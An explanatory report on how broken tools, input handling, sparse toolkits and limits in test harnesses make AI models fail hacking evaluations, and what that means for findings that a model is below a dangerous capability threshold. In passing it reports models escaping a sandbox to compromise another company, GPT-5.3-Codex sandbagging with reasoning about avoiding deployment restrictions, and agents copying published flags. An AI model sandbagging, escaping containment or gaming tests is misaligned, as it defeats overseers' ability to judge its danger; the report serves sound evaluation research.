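# Harness friction: how faulty and limited test setups affect findings that an AI model is below a dangerous capability threshold

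## How hacking tests feed into capability threshold decisions

Harness friction means faults or limits in a test setup that make an AI model fail tasks it has the skill to solve. It can affect any test of a model that acts through software. In cybersecurity, it matters for safety decisions because AI developers use a new model's results on hacking tasks to decide how tightly to guard the model. They take a low score as reassurance, but that reassurance is unfounded if the model scored low because a tool was missing or the run stopped too early.

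### The parts of a hacking test

The model in such a test is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or scan a network on its own. It needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits, and turns its output into actions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the loop repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps, until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. The full log of the run is called the transcript. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the working agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, and any score belongs to that pair. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompts, tools and feedback loops a "scaffold" and uses "evaluation harness"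 only for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the run. In wider use, "harness" covers both.

Evaluators run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain any attack launched in a test, but containment can fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Isolation also makes a test less realistic, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), since real attackers usually have internet access.

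Most of the tasks are either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that the model solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag, for instance by breaking into a vulnerable web server and reading a file. Scoring is simple because the submitted string is either right or wrong. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many connected steps. "The Last Ones", a range built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

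Evaluators cap the tokens (words or pieces of words), turns, time or money for each attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. The most important limit is the token budget, which is the number of tokens a model may read and write during one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* states the assumption behind these caps, which is that a larger budget would not have changed the result much.

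Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, budgets or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. A test under-elicits a model when it misses ability that plausible extra effort would have revealed.

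### From a threat to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all member companies of this industry body have published such a framework and list advanced cyber threats in it as a key risk. CSIS compares a threshold to a gate, the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Gekker and colleagues work through a specific example. They start from a decision (whether to allow deployment) and a threat (software developers employed at critical infrastructure who turn against it). From these they derive the decisive skill, which is moving from machine to machine inside a network. They then set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

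The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case of this sequence from February 2026. The threat was sustained hacking campaigns that cause severe harm. OpenAI reviewed past incidents of this kind and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. A model reaches the threshold, called "High", roughly when it removes the existing bottlenecks to scaling such operations.

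Benchmarks do not measure that directly, so OpenAI used proxies: professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, a public benchmark of real web-application flaws called CVE-Bench, and 15 cyber range scenarios. For the capture-the-flag tasks, the model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed and a harness for running them. It had 16 attempts at each range scenario, and one success counted as a pass. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks because it had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own infrastructure.

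GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag tasks. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%, and passed 12 range scenarios, up from 8. It was the first model to clear OpenAI's bar on all three benchmarks, which OpenAI regards as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was over the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. The safeguards that followed included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and accounts, and checking the identity of users who often used the riskier abilities.

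By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the results of earlier models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, together with other evidence, and concluded that they did not reach High. The stated reason for GPT-5.2-Codex was insufficient operational consistency. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark that OpenAI links to consistency, the two models' scores differed by three percentage points, or about three runs, given 34 tasks with three attempts each. Nothing in the system card suggests that faulty runs produced the gap, and the reviewers also had the range results. But under a rule that a model must clear every bar, a depressed score on any one benchmark is enough to keep it below the threshold.

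### Why success and failure weigh differently

A genuine success on a hacking test shows that the model has the ability tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, completed the cyber range The Last Ones from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The seven incomplete attempts matter for estimating how reliably the model succeeds, but they are not evidence that it lacks the ability. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents found the flag in a blog post, and these do not count as genuine successes. A success also shows ability only under the conditions of the test. The Last Ones had no active defenders, so AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended networks.

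The same model failed another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, not the industrial part the range was meant to test.

A failure may come from the model, the harness, the task or the limits, and the score alone does not show which. Statisticians call this a confound, meaning a second factor that affects the result and that the test has not separated from the factor of interest. If a learner keeps stalling during a driving test in a car with a worn clutch, the examiner cannot tell whether the learner or the clutch caused it. To find out, the examiner can put the learner in another car, or a good driver in this one.

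Zhang and colleagues did much the same with AI agents, on general tasks rather than hacking specifically. They ran several models through each of four harnesses on matched tasks. The best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. An evaluator therefore cannot pick one good harness and treat it as neutral, since it may suit one model and hold another back.

Suppose a faulty setup makes a model with the necessary skill fail half the time, while a model without the skill always fails. A failure is then only twice as likely from the unskilled model as from the skilled one, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. A single success shows that the model has it. Repeating the test helps if the faults occur at random, because a skilled model will eventually succeed. If the fault is constant, such as an essential program missing from the sandbox, both models fail every time and repetition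 doesn't help the evaluator tell them apart.

Limits have the same effect as constant faults. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, for weak and strong models alike. Some evaluators now mark doubtful results. For example, the charts of cyber results in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) mark the tasks where bugs in the virtual machines may have affected the outcome.

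### Friction, refusal, sandbagging and incapacity

Harness friction is one of several reasons why a model may score low, and the remedies differ.

Friction occurs when a model tries a task and has the skill to complete it, but something outside the model interferes, such as a tool that returns errors or a time limit that expires mid-attack. When the obstacle is easily fixed and unrelated to skill, the result is a spurious failure. Evaluators deal with friction by repairing or expanding the test setup and rerunning the test.

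Refusals occur when a model has been trained not to help with hacking or when a filter blocks its output. Kirgis and colleagues also count unwarranted refusals as friction, but fixing the tools won't prevent them, so testers remove the safeguards or adjust the scoring instead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI ran its hardest range with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. In describing its biology tests, OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one of those tests, a 30% rate of refusals and deliberately softened answers accounted for an apparent dip in a model's score. Without the correction, a model could look less capable merely because it was more cautious, even though a malicious user who got around that caution could still use the ability.

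Sandbagging is when a model that could solve a task deliberately gives a worse answer. It is harder to detect than a refusal because it can look like a real inability to do the task. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on question-and-answer tests in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A better harness does not prevent sandbagging. If anything, a low score would be more convincing when the test ran smoothly.

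The remaining explanation for a failure is a real lack of skill, which is what evaluators claim when they find a model below a threshold. They mostly infer this by ruling out the other explanations, though sometimes they can test for it more directly. One of OpenAI's range scenarios required the model to reverse-engineer a modified program and exploit it. Earlier models solved it only when testers gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them. Since the earlier models could do the rest of the task, they probably failed without the addresses because they couldn't do the analysis, not because a tool was broken.

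### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Under the safety frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Contracted evaluators supply part of the evidence. For example, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. Government institutes also run tests, sometimes with developers' cooperation. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assess some models jointly, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The access that any of these evaluators have affects their results. OpenAI reports that for one set of AISI tests, its misuse filters were off and the agents had internet access so that they could find their own tools, as an attacker's agents would.

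Different testers can get different results from the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but solved none in the hardest tier and never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". But if their results do differ, Irregular's failures cannot disprove the capability that OpenAI's successes showed, and OpenAI did not treat them as if they could. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical", the level above High. By September it had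 concluded that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the consequences of finding that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and initially reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It also warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If such a finding is wrong, users and defenders face these delays and restrictions needlessly, and Gekker and colleagues add that people may stop trusting the tests by the time a real danger appears. After a wrong below-threshold finding, the model is released without the stronger safeguards, and attackers with better tools and a larger budget than the test allowed may discover the missed ability before the evaluators do.

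Evaluators and their critics disagree about what can be concluded from a low score. One view is that a low score counts only after evaluators have repaired and strengthened the setup. Another is that evaluators should choose the setup in advance and match it to a stated attacker, so that it is clear what the score measures. The most sceptical view is that failed tests cannot establish that a model is below a threshold, however good the setup.

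## How faults and limits in the test setup turn into failed tasks

To judge between these views, it helps to know how a test setup makes a capable model fail and whether rerunning the test would reveal the problem. The documented cases fall into four kinds: broken tools or targets, a harness that mishandles the model's output, a toolkit that lacks something the task needs, and limits that end the run or hide information from the model.

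### Broken tooling

When a model calls a program that isn't installed in the sandbox, it gets back a message such as "command not found". A tool that crashes may return an error or nothing. If the target has gone down, every request times out, which from inside the sandbox looks much like a firewall or a wrong address. The model may then spend the rest of the run on an obstacle that isn't part of the task.

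Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*, an audit from the security company ProjectDiscovery, started with 60 web targets and discarded six because they were broken. The best open model in the audit, Kimi K3, solved 45 of the remaining 54, or 83%. If the six broken targets had been counted as failures, its score would have been 75%.

Capture-the-flag benchmarks are prone to this problem because they reuse puzzles from past competitions, and organisers do little to maintain the servers and files afterwards. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, went through the 340 tasks in three such benchmarks. After repairs, they still could not set up 17 of them, because of problems such as dead servers and missing files. The number of faulty tasks depends on the criterion. *CyberEvolver* (2026) leaves out eight of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, one of the three benchmarks, because they would not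 start reliably. *CTFusion* (2026) lists 26 tasks in the same benchmark that needed changes, including nine without the files for building their containers and five with incomplete puzzle files.

Large developers have similar trouble. Besides the six CVE-Bench tasks, OpenAI had to leave out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. Leaving out a broken task reduces coverage but avoids the false failure it would produce if it stayed in the test.

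Missing packages can gradually use up a run. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, describes a run that alternated between installing software, changing proxy settings and clearing locked files. Many attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download, about 42% of setup commands returned errors, and the run scored zero. This case is hard to classify because setting up the software was the task, and a better strategy might have worked. In a hacking test, where installation is only preparation, the same loop would use up part of the budget before the model had tried anything the test was meant to measure.

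### Input handling

A model acts by writing a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness parses the message, extracts the command and passes it to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Each of these steps has its own rules for quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks, so a correct script can reach the shell with its line breaks turned into ordinary characters. The model then gets back a syntax error for code it wrote correctly.

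Some faults produce no error message. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate a computer through its screen and mouse, compares what models sent with what harnesses carried out. One harness turned an instruction to scroll down by five clicks into scrolling up by 600. The scrolling test failed in all six repetitions before the repair and passed in all six afterwards. Another harness silently ran only the first of several tool calls. The comparison also caught an error by a model, which described a triple-click but sent a double-click. These weren't hacking tests, but a hacking harness also has to translate tool calls into actions.

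The boundary is less clear in one of Koyalwar's cases. A model worked out an entire attack but failed because it had not encoded an ampersand in web form data. Ampersands separate form fields, so an unencoded one splits a value in two. The model made the mistake, but a tool that encoded form values automatically would have prevented it. Whether this counts as friction depends on whether the attacker in question would have such a tool.

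Typed tools are one remedy for malformed input. They accept only arguments of a declared form, whereas a raw shell takes any text. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) built a capture-the-flag harness around such tools in *STRIATUM-CTF*. If the model gives a port number above 65,535, for example, the harness rejects the call before anything runs and returns a structured error, which the model can use to correct the call. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15 challenges, three times under each of four levels of written guidance, 180 runs in all. The model succeeded in 77.8% of runs with the least guidance and 86.7% with the most, a difference that could easily be chance at this sample size.

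All 180 runs used the same tools, so the results can't show whether typed tools are better than a raw shell. Hugglestone and colleagues leave that comparison for later work, which they say should keep the challenges and installed programs the same and change only the interface. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares typed tools with a command line, but only on a single software task. It mainly measures cost, and its comparison within each harness was inconclusive.

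STRIATUM-CTF used typed tools, but in some runs the tool server still accepted a valid call and never answered, which used up the rest of the model's 60 minutes. Hugglestone and colleagues acknowledge that the server, not the model's reasoning, caused some of the recorded failures. They cannot say how many because they kept no logs of individual calls.

Interactive programs can hang in a harness built for single commands, because it waits for each program to exit before returning the output. A debugger, which pauses another program so that the user can inspect it, stays open for the next instruction, so the model gets no output until the call times out. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), a test of an attack agent on a simulated company network, a file-access program started without a password would wait for someone to type one until the harness stopped it after ten minutes. Runs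 were limited to two hours, so twelve such calls would have used up a whole run.

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source hacking harnesses and two general coding agents, read more than 1,500 logs, and found the same fault. In one run, the harness called a program that had failed to install. The operating system asked whether to install it, and the run stalled. Most of the harnesses could read a program's output but could not detect that the program was waiting for an answer.

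Abramovich and colleagues designed EnIGMA, a capture-the-flag harness from 2024, to deal with this. Its interactive tools include a debugger and a connection to a remote server, which both stay open between the model's turns. The model can therefore pause a program, read the result and choose its next step, while the ordinary shell stays free for other commands. EnIGMA also offers a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like readable code.

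How much a model loses without such tools is less certain. *CTFusion* compared EnIGMA with D-CIPHER, a harness that divides the work among several agents. Averaged over three models, EnIGMA solved 16.3% of the NYU CTF Bench tasks and D-CIPHER solved 12.6%, but the harnesses differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the interactive tools. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) better isolates the effect of a debugger, though it tested coding agents. Adding a persistent debugger to an agent that already had a shell raised its success rate only from 56.7% to about 58%, with either of two models. Agents given the debugger instead of the shell performed differently from those with the shell, but the paper attributes that difference to the loss of the shell. Some binary puzzles may depend much more on a live debugger, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the lack of one explains a low score.

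### Sparse toolkits

A sparse toolkit works as intended but lacks something useful. For example, the model may look for a decompiler that isn't installed, or try to download one in a sandbox with no network access. Evaluators sometimes restrict tools on purpose to keep results comparable. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) supplies debuggers and tools for reading or reconstructing the target's code, but disables the agents' own shell access, file editing and web search so that every agent works through the same interface.

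A longer list of tools does not necessarily help. Peng and colleagues tested one harness with 30 tools and again with 115. It scored 55 with the smaller set and 58 with the full set, a difference they consider more likely to be due to chance than to the tools. With the smaller set, the model partly made up for missing tools by writing its own code. Python runs made up 11% of its tool calls on easy challenges and 29% on medium ones. It still solved none of the hard challenges, but it did little better on them with the full set. On one challenge, the full set included a tool made for the task, but the model never called it.

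The tools a harness makes the model use may matter more than how many it has. The two general coding agents in the comparison, with little more than a short prompt and a terminal, scored 72 and 69 and beat most of the specialised harnesses. Tinyctfer, a specialised harness that ran on the coding agent that scored 69, did worse than that agent did alone. It made the model write a Python script for each check instead of running a command directly in the terminal, and each script could fail through a syntax error or a timeout. It also kept less of the result. After one failed attempt, Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked the input, while the plain terminal kept the site's message identifying the rejected character.

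A missing tool is a more serious problem when the agent has no network access. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, the agent reliably noticed when a program was absent and installed it from a public package repository. When it could not open a graphical analysis program, it installed a small command-line tool and used that to read the data. In a sealed sandbox, neither workaround would have been possible unless the evaluators had provided the software in advance. Even with network access, the agent had only a Linux machine to work from, although many tools for attacking this type of network run best on Windows.

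Network access can let an agent look up the answers. When *CTFusion* gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, the agent often found published solutions to the benchmark's puzzles and sometimes copied the flag. An evaluator who blocks network access to prevent this may also stop the model from getting tools that the sandbox lacks.

### Limits

A limit can stop a run that was going well. Peng and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had found the flaw in a website and where to exploit it, but reached the harness's limit of 30 rounds. The run scored zero, the same as if the model had found nothing.

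Harnesses also have different rules for ending a run. Peng and colleagues tested one that ends the run whenever the model takes a turn without calling a tool. On some challenges, GPT-5.2 stopped exploring after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds and began to summarise, which ended the run. The model scored 55 in that harness and 74 in another. The stopping rule explains only part of this gap, because the model's choice of tools also contributed and it sometimes gave up early in the second harness too.

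Whether a task limit is set in dollars or turns can favour one model over another. EnIGMA originally allowed $3 per task, which gives a model with expensive tokens fewer turns. Zhuo and colleagues replaced this cap with a limit of 40 turns for every model. *CTFusion* kept a cap of about $3, and running out of money was among the most common reasons its agents failed.

Other limits can hide information from the model without ending the run. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and the output of a network scan can fill it. If the harness passes everything on, the session may crash, as happened in one of Peng and colleagues' runs when a single tool result was larger than the whole window. If the harness shortens the history, the model may lose an early clue it needs later. One harness kept only the ten latest messages, and its agents kept repeating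 things they had already tried. It also included a tool for saving important findings, but its developers had never connected the tool to any agent. Another harness began to summarise the history at 6,400 tokens, before the model had followed up many of its leads.

Raising a limit does not always help. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, varied the maximum number of tokens that D-CIPHER allowed a model to produce at a time. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 50 challenges with a maximum of 4,096 tokens and 10 with a maximum of 8,192. The model attempted each challenge only once per setting, so chance may explain some of the drop. Still, the result is a reason to test several settings rather than assume that the highest limit is best.

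Evaluators must also decide which of these failures to count against the model. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, retries a run after a temporary fault in the model provider, the container or the grader, and never scores the faulty run. It does score malformed tool calls, overflowing context and exhausted budgets as failures. Counting these as failures makes sense when measuring how well an agent works within a given setup, but it is riskier for a below-threshold finding, because a run that exhausted its budget gives little information about what the model could do with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the agent solved the task and whether the run ended properly.

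### What friction does to a score

A simple model shows how much these faults can matter. Let p be the model's true skill, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed in a working setup, and let f be the share of attempts that friction blocks. The expected score is then

score = (1 − f) × p

With p = 0.60 and f = 0.25, the score is (1 − f) × p = 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.50, the model scores below it even though p is above it. Any f above one sixth would put this model's score below the threshold.

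The table shows how much repetition helps against random and constant faults, if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds.

| Where the faults fall | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| On a random 25% of attempts | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| On every attempt at the same 25% of tasks | 0.45 | 0.74 |

If faults affect attempts at random, as when a server occasionally drops a connection, every attempt has a 0.45 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 0.95. If the faults always affect the same quarter of tasks, the model can solve only the rest, and the chance is 0.75 × (1 − 0.40⁵), or about 0.74. More attempts would bring the chance close to 1 if the faults are random, but it can never exceed 0.75 if they always affect the same tasks.

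The 0.50 threshold applies to single attempts, so an evaluator can't compare it with the five-attempt figures. Those need their own threshold, because extra attempts raise the score even when nothing is wrong with the setup.

Longer tasks are more vulnerable because each step adds another chance of a fault. If each step has a 5% chance of a fatal fault, about 36% of 20-step runs (0.95²⁰) would avoid one. A model with p = 0.60 would then score about 0.22. Over 32 steps, the length of the range The Last Ones, only about 19% of runs would avoid a fatal fault. To keep 90% of 20-step runs free of fatal faults, evaluators would have to hold the chance of one to about 0.5% per step.

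### What the arithmetic assumes

Models often work around faults that the formula counts as fatal. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, an average of 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. If each invalid command had ended the run, only about one in 7,000 runs of 20 commands would have been completed. But the agent obtained at least one valid user login in every run, because the harness returned the error messages and the agent used them to correct its commands. This worked less well when the message was misleading. Several security tools report a wrong password as a network error, so the agent could not tell what to fix.

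*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On business software tasks, successful and failed runs had similar rates of tool errors, so single errors did not usually decide the outcome. In the 20-step example, the share of intact runs rises from 36% to 60% if the model overcomes half of the faults, and to 82% if it overcomes four in five. The value of f therefore depends on the model as well as the setup, and a strong model may lose fewer runs to friction than a weak one in the same sandbox.

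The table also assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every task. Real results are more uneven. In the STRIATUM-CTF runs, the model solved nine of the 15 challenges every time, while under the sparsest guidance it never solved two of the others. In the extreme case, a model always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. If faults occur at random, five attempts raise its score from 0.45 to almost 0.60. If the faults always affect the same quarter of the tasks, spread evenly over those it can and cannot solve, its score stays at 0.45 however many attempts it gets.

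Faults may also be spread unevenly across tasks. Shao and colleagues found that agents did worse in categories such as binary exploitation, and suggest that having to interact with a live server made those tasks more fragile. If friction is concentrated in the long, server-based tasks that most resemble a real attack, an average over the whole benchmark will understate its effect on the results that matter most for a threshold. The formula also leaves out faults that raise a score, such as a target that exposes its flag without an attack.

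Evidence on the size of f gives some support to evaluators who trust their low scores. When Shao and colleagues had an AI judge sort D-CIPHER's failures into 21 categories, knowledge gaps were the most common and infrastructure faults were in the least common quarter. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), an audit of 6,028 transcripts from varied hard tasks, found that wrong answers and faulty algorithms were among the dominant errors for every leading model it covered, both in the developers' own harnesses and in a plainer one. Such counts can miss friction that looks like incapacity, since a model without a suitable tool may appear unable to write the exploit. Close to a threshold, even a little friction can change the finding. A model with a true success rate of 0.52 falls below 0.50 if 4% of the tasks are broken, which is the share of NYU CTF Bench that *CyberEvolver* had to leave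 out.

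## The view that a low score counts only after the setup has been repaired and strengthened

Holders of this view say evaluators should repair broken tasks before trusting a low score, because a few such tasks can put a capable model below a threshold. They also want evaluators to strengthen a setup that works but is weak, because an attacker would. A criminal who finds a program missing will install it, and one whose agent keeps losing track of its findings will rewrite the agent. Evaluators who skip both steps test a weaker system than the one defenders will face.

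The most detailed procedure built on this premise is a set of example guidelines published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI agents could cause catastrophic harm. METR wrote the guidelines with general autonomous abilities in mind but meant them to suit other kinds of test too. One reason METR gives for testing an enhanced model is that people who download or steal a model, or who work for its developer, can fine-tune it. Even if nobody outside can do that, a widely released model will have many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to put a limit on "what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling". METR adds that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluators actively try to draw that ability out.

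AISI starts from the same concern about what skilled or malicious users might unlock, and its elicitation checklist includes detecting and fixing "egregious failures".

No evaluator can try everything that attackers might try, so METR's approach is to do a moderate amount of elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and treat those with an easy fix as already fixed.

### METR's procedure

Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness they have. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or harness, evaluators use the best-performing one.

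The evaluators then sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR counts a failure as spurious only if it is unrelated to skill, is easy to fix, and has a fix that would also work on almost any other set of tasks. Bugs always qualify, such as when the harness cuts off the task instructions, a necessary file is missing, or the sandbox is more restrictive than intended. Some habits of the model also qualify, such as refusing a task or giving up with most of the token budget left, so METR's category is wider than harness friction. It would probably include the runs that GPT-5.2 ended early by summarising instead of exploring further.

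A "real" failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in the run. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix is easy for one task but might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help with that task but lead to mistakes on others.

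METR counts a failure as real even if a better tool would prevent it, as long as that tool would take a lot of work to identify or build. A well-funded attacker might do that work, so a real failure in METR's sense does not prove that the model lacks the skill the task requires.

The evaluators practise on a development set of tasks and take the score from a separate test set, which stops them from tuning the agent to the tasks it is scored on. On the development set, they fix or work around every spurious failure and try to reduce other failures through training or a better harness. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing.

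On the test set, evaluators leave real failures uncorrected. When a failure is spurious, they can fix the fault and rerun the task, fix it and continue the run from that point, or count the run as a success. They can treat tradeoffs the same way, or count them as failures if they have already made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set.

Evaluators also read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why it did, so that an outsider can check the explanation against the transcript. Finally, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better, which ideally another team would then test. METR does not expect them to rule out that someone who tried 100 strategies might find one that brought large gains within a week. That limit is reasonable for one team, but the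 users of a widely released model may collectively try far more than 100 strategies.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not tested whether the types of failure are natural groupings or whether they respond to fixes as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Whether repairs overstate ability

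An evaluator who counts a spurious failure as a success gives the model credit for something it did not do. Without the fault, the model might have failed later in the same run for another reason. In the earlier example, a model with a true skill of p = 0.60 scored 0.45 because friction blocked a share f = 0.25 of its attempts. If evaluators count every blocked run as a success, the score becomes

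(1 − f) × p + f = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

which is 0.10 too high. Repairing the faults and rerunning the blocked attempts would give 0.60 on average. The overstatement equals f × (1 − p), so it is worst for weak models. One with a true success rate of 0.10 would score 0.325.

Evaluators can check whether setup faults could have caused a below-threshold finding by counting every spurious failure as a success. If this inflated score is still below the threshold, those faults can't have caused the finding, and the evaluators can skip the reruns. If the score rises above the threshold, for example from 0.45 to 0.70 against a threshold of 0.50, they have to repair the setup and run the test again. Both conclusions depend on the evaluators having recognised all the spurious failures.

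METR's guidelines include some protection against repairs that inflate the score. If an agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. In that case, METR suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version. METR is also wary of fixes that apply to only one case. If a browsing tool can't display a web page that a task requires, and the only repair is special code for that page, METR treats the failure as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug.

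METR's rules on selective reruns mostly guard against scores that are too low. Evaluators may not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total, and METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. If a success looks suspicious, evaluators may alter and rerun the task only if they find a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become significantly easier. A surprisingly high score is not enough to show that the model had memorised the solution.

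METR worries that someone might explain away an alarming result by declaring successes spurious. Guarding against that is a sensible priority in a safety test, but it biases scores upwards. The objection therefore has some force against treating the corrected score as a best estimate of ability, but less against using it as a cautious upper estimate.

METR also proposes, but does not firmly require, testing the procedure itself. Evaluators can apply it to a familiar model and see whether the score is reasonable. They can also use a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the lock should make no difference to the final score.

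### How METR has applied the approach

METR's later tests, which covered software and research tasks more than hacking, show how this approach works in practice. In September 2024 it tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* says METR had a few days with an earlier version and then less than a week with the model itself. In a basic harness, o1-preview did worse than models already available to the public and seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. METR then adapted the harness, for instance by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview matched the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

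Even after this work, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and few seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. In the same document, OpenAI, which had run its own tests, rated the model low risk for autonomy.

Soon afterwards, METR tested a version of the full o1 model and judged about 70% of its failures to be spurious. One METR researcher cautioned that this category was broad, and that in experiments with earlier models a small effort had fixed only about half of the problems classed as spurious. If the same held for o1, quick repairs would have removed the cause of about 35% of its failures. That would still be a large correction, though some of the repaired runs would have failed anyway.

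By 2025 METR was summarising its results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released that November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes. Its staff had read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model, as they had for GPT-5. Some failures were genuine, but others were spurious because the tasks were ambiguous or required something the harness did not allow. When METR dropped seven such tasks from its set of 170, the estimate rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the faults had not distorted the comparison between the two models.

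METR called this check "highly biased" because it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. The correction didn't change METR's conclusion, because the estimate was still only about 5 hours 15 minutes with the seven tasks removed and every instance of cheating counted as a success. METR thought even 20 hours was too low to pose the risks it was assessing, which were drastically faster AI research and models that could survive and spread on their own. METR didn't need to find every fault because its estimate was so far below 20 hours, a margin an evaluator lacks when a model scores just under a threshold.

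METR also relied on OpenAI for part of what the 2024 guidelines had asked evaluators to declare. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and METR took this on trust. METR had used a similar checklist for GPT-5, and its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

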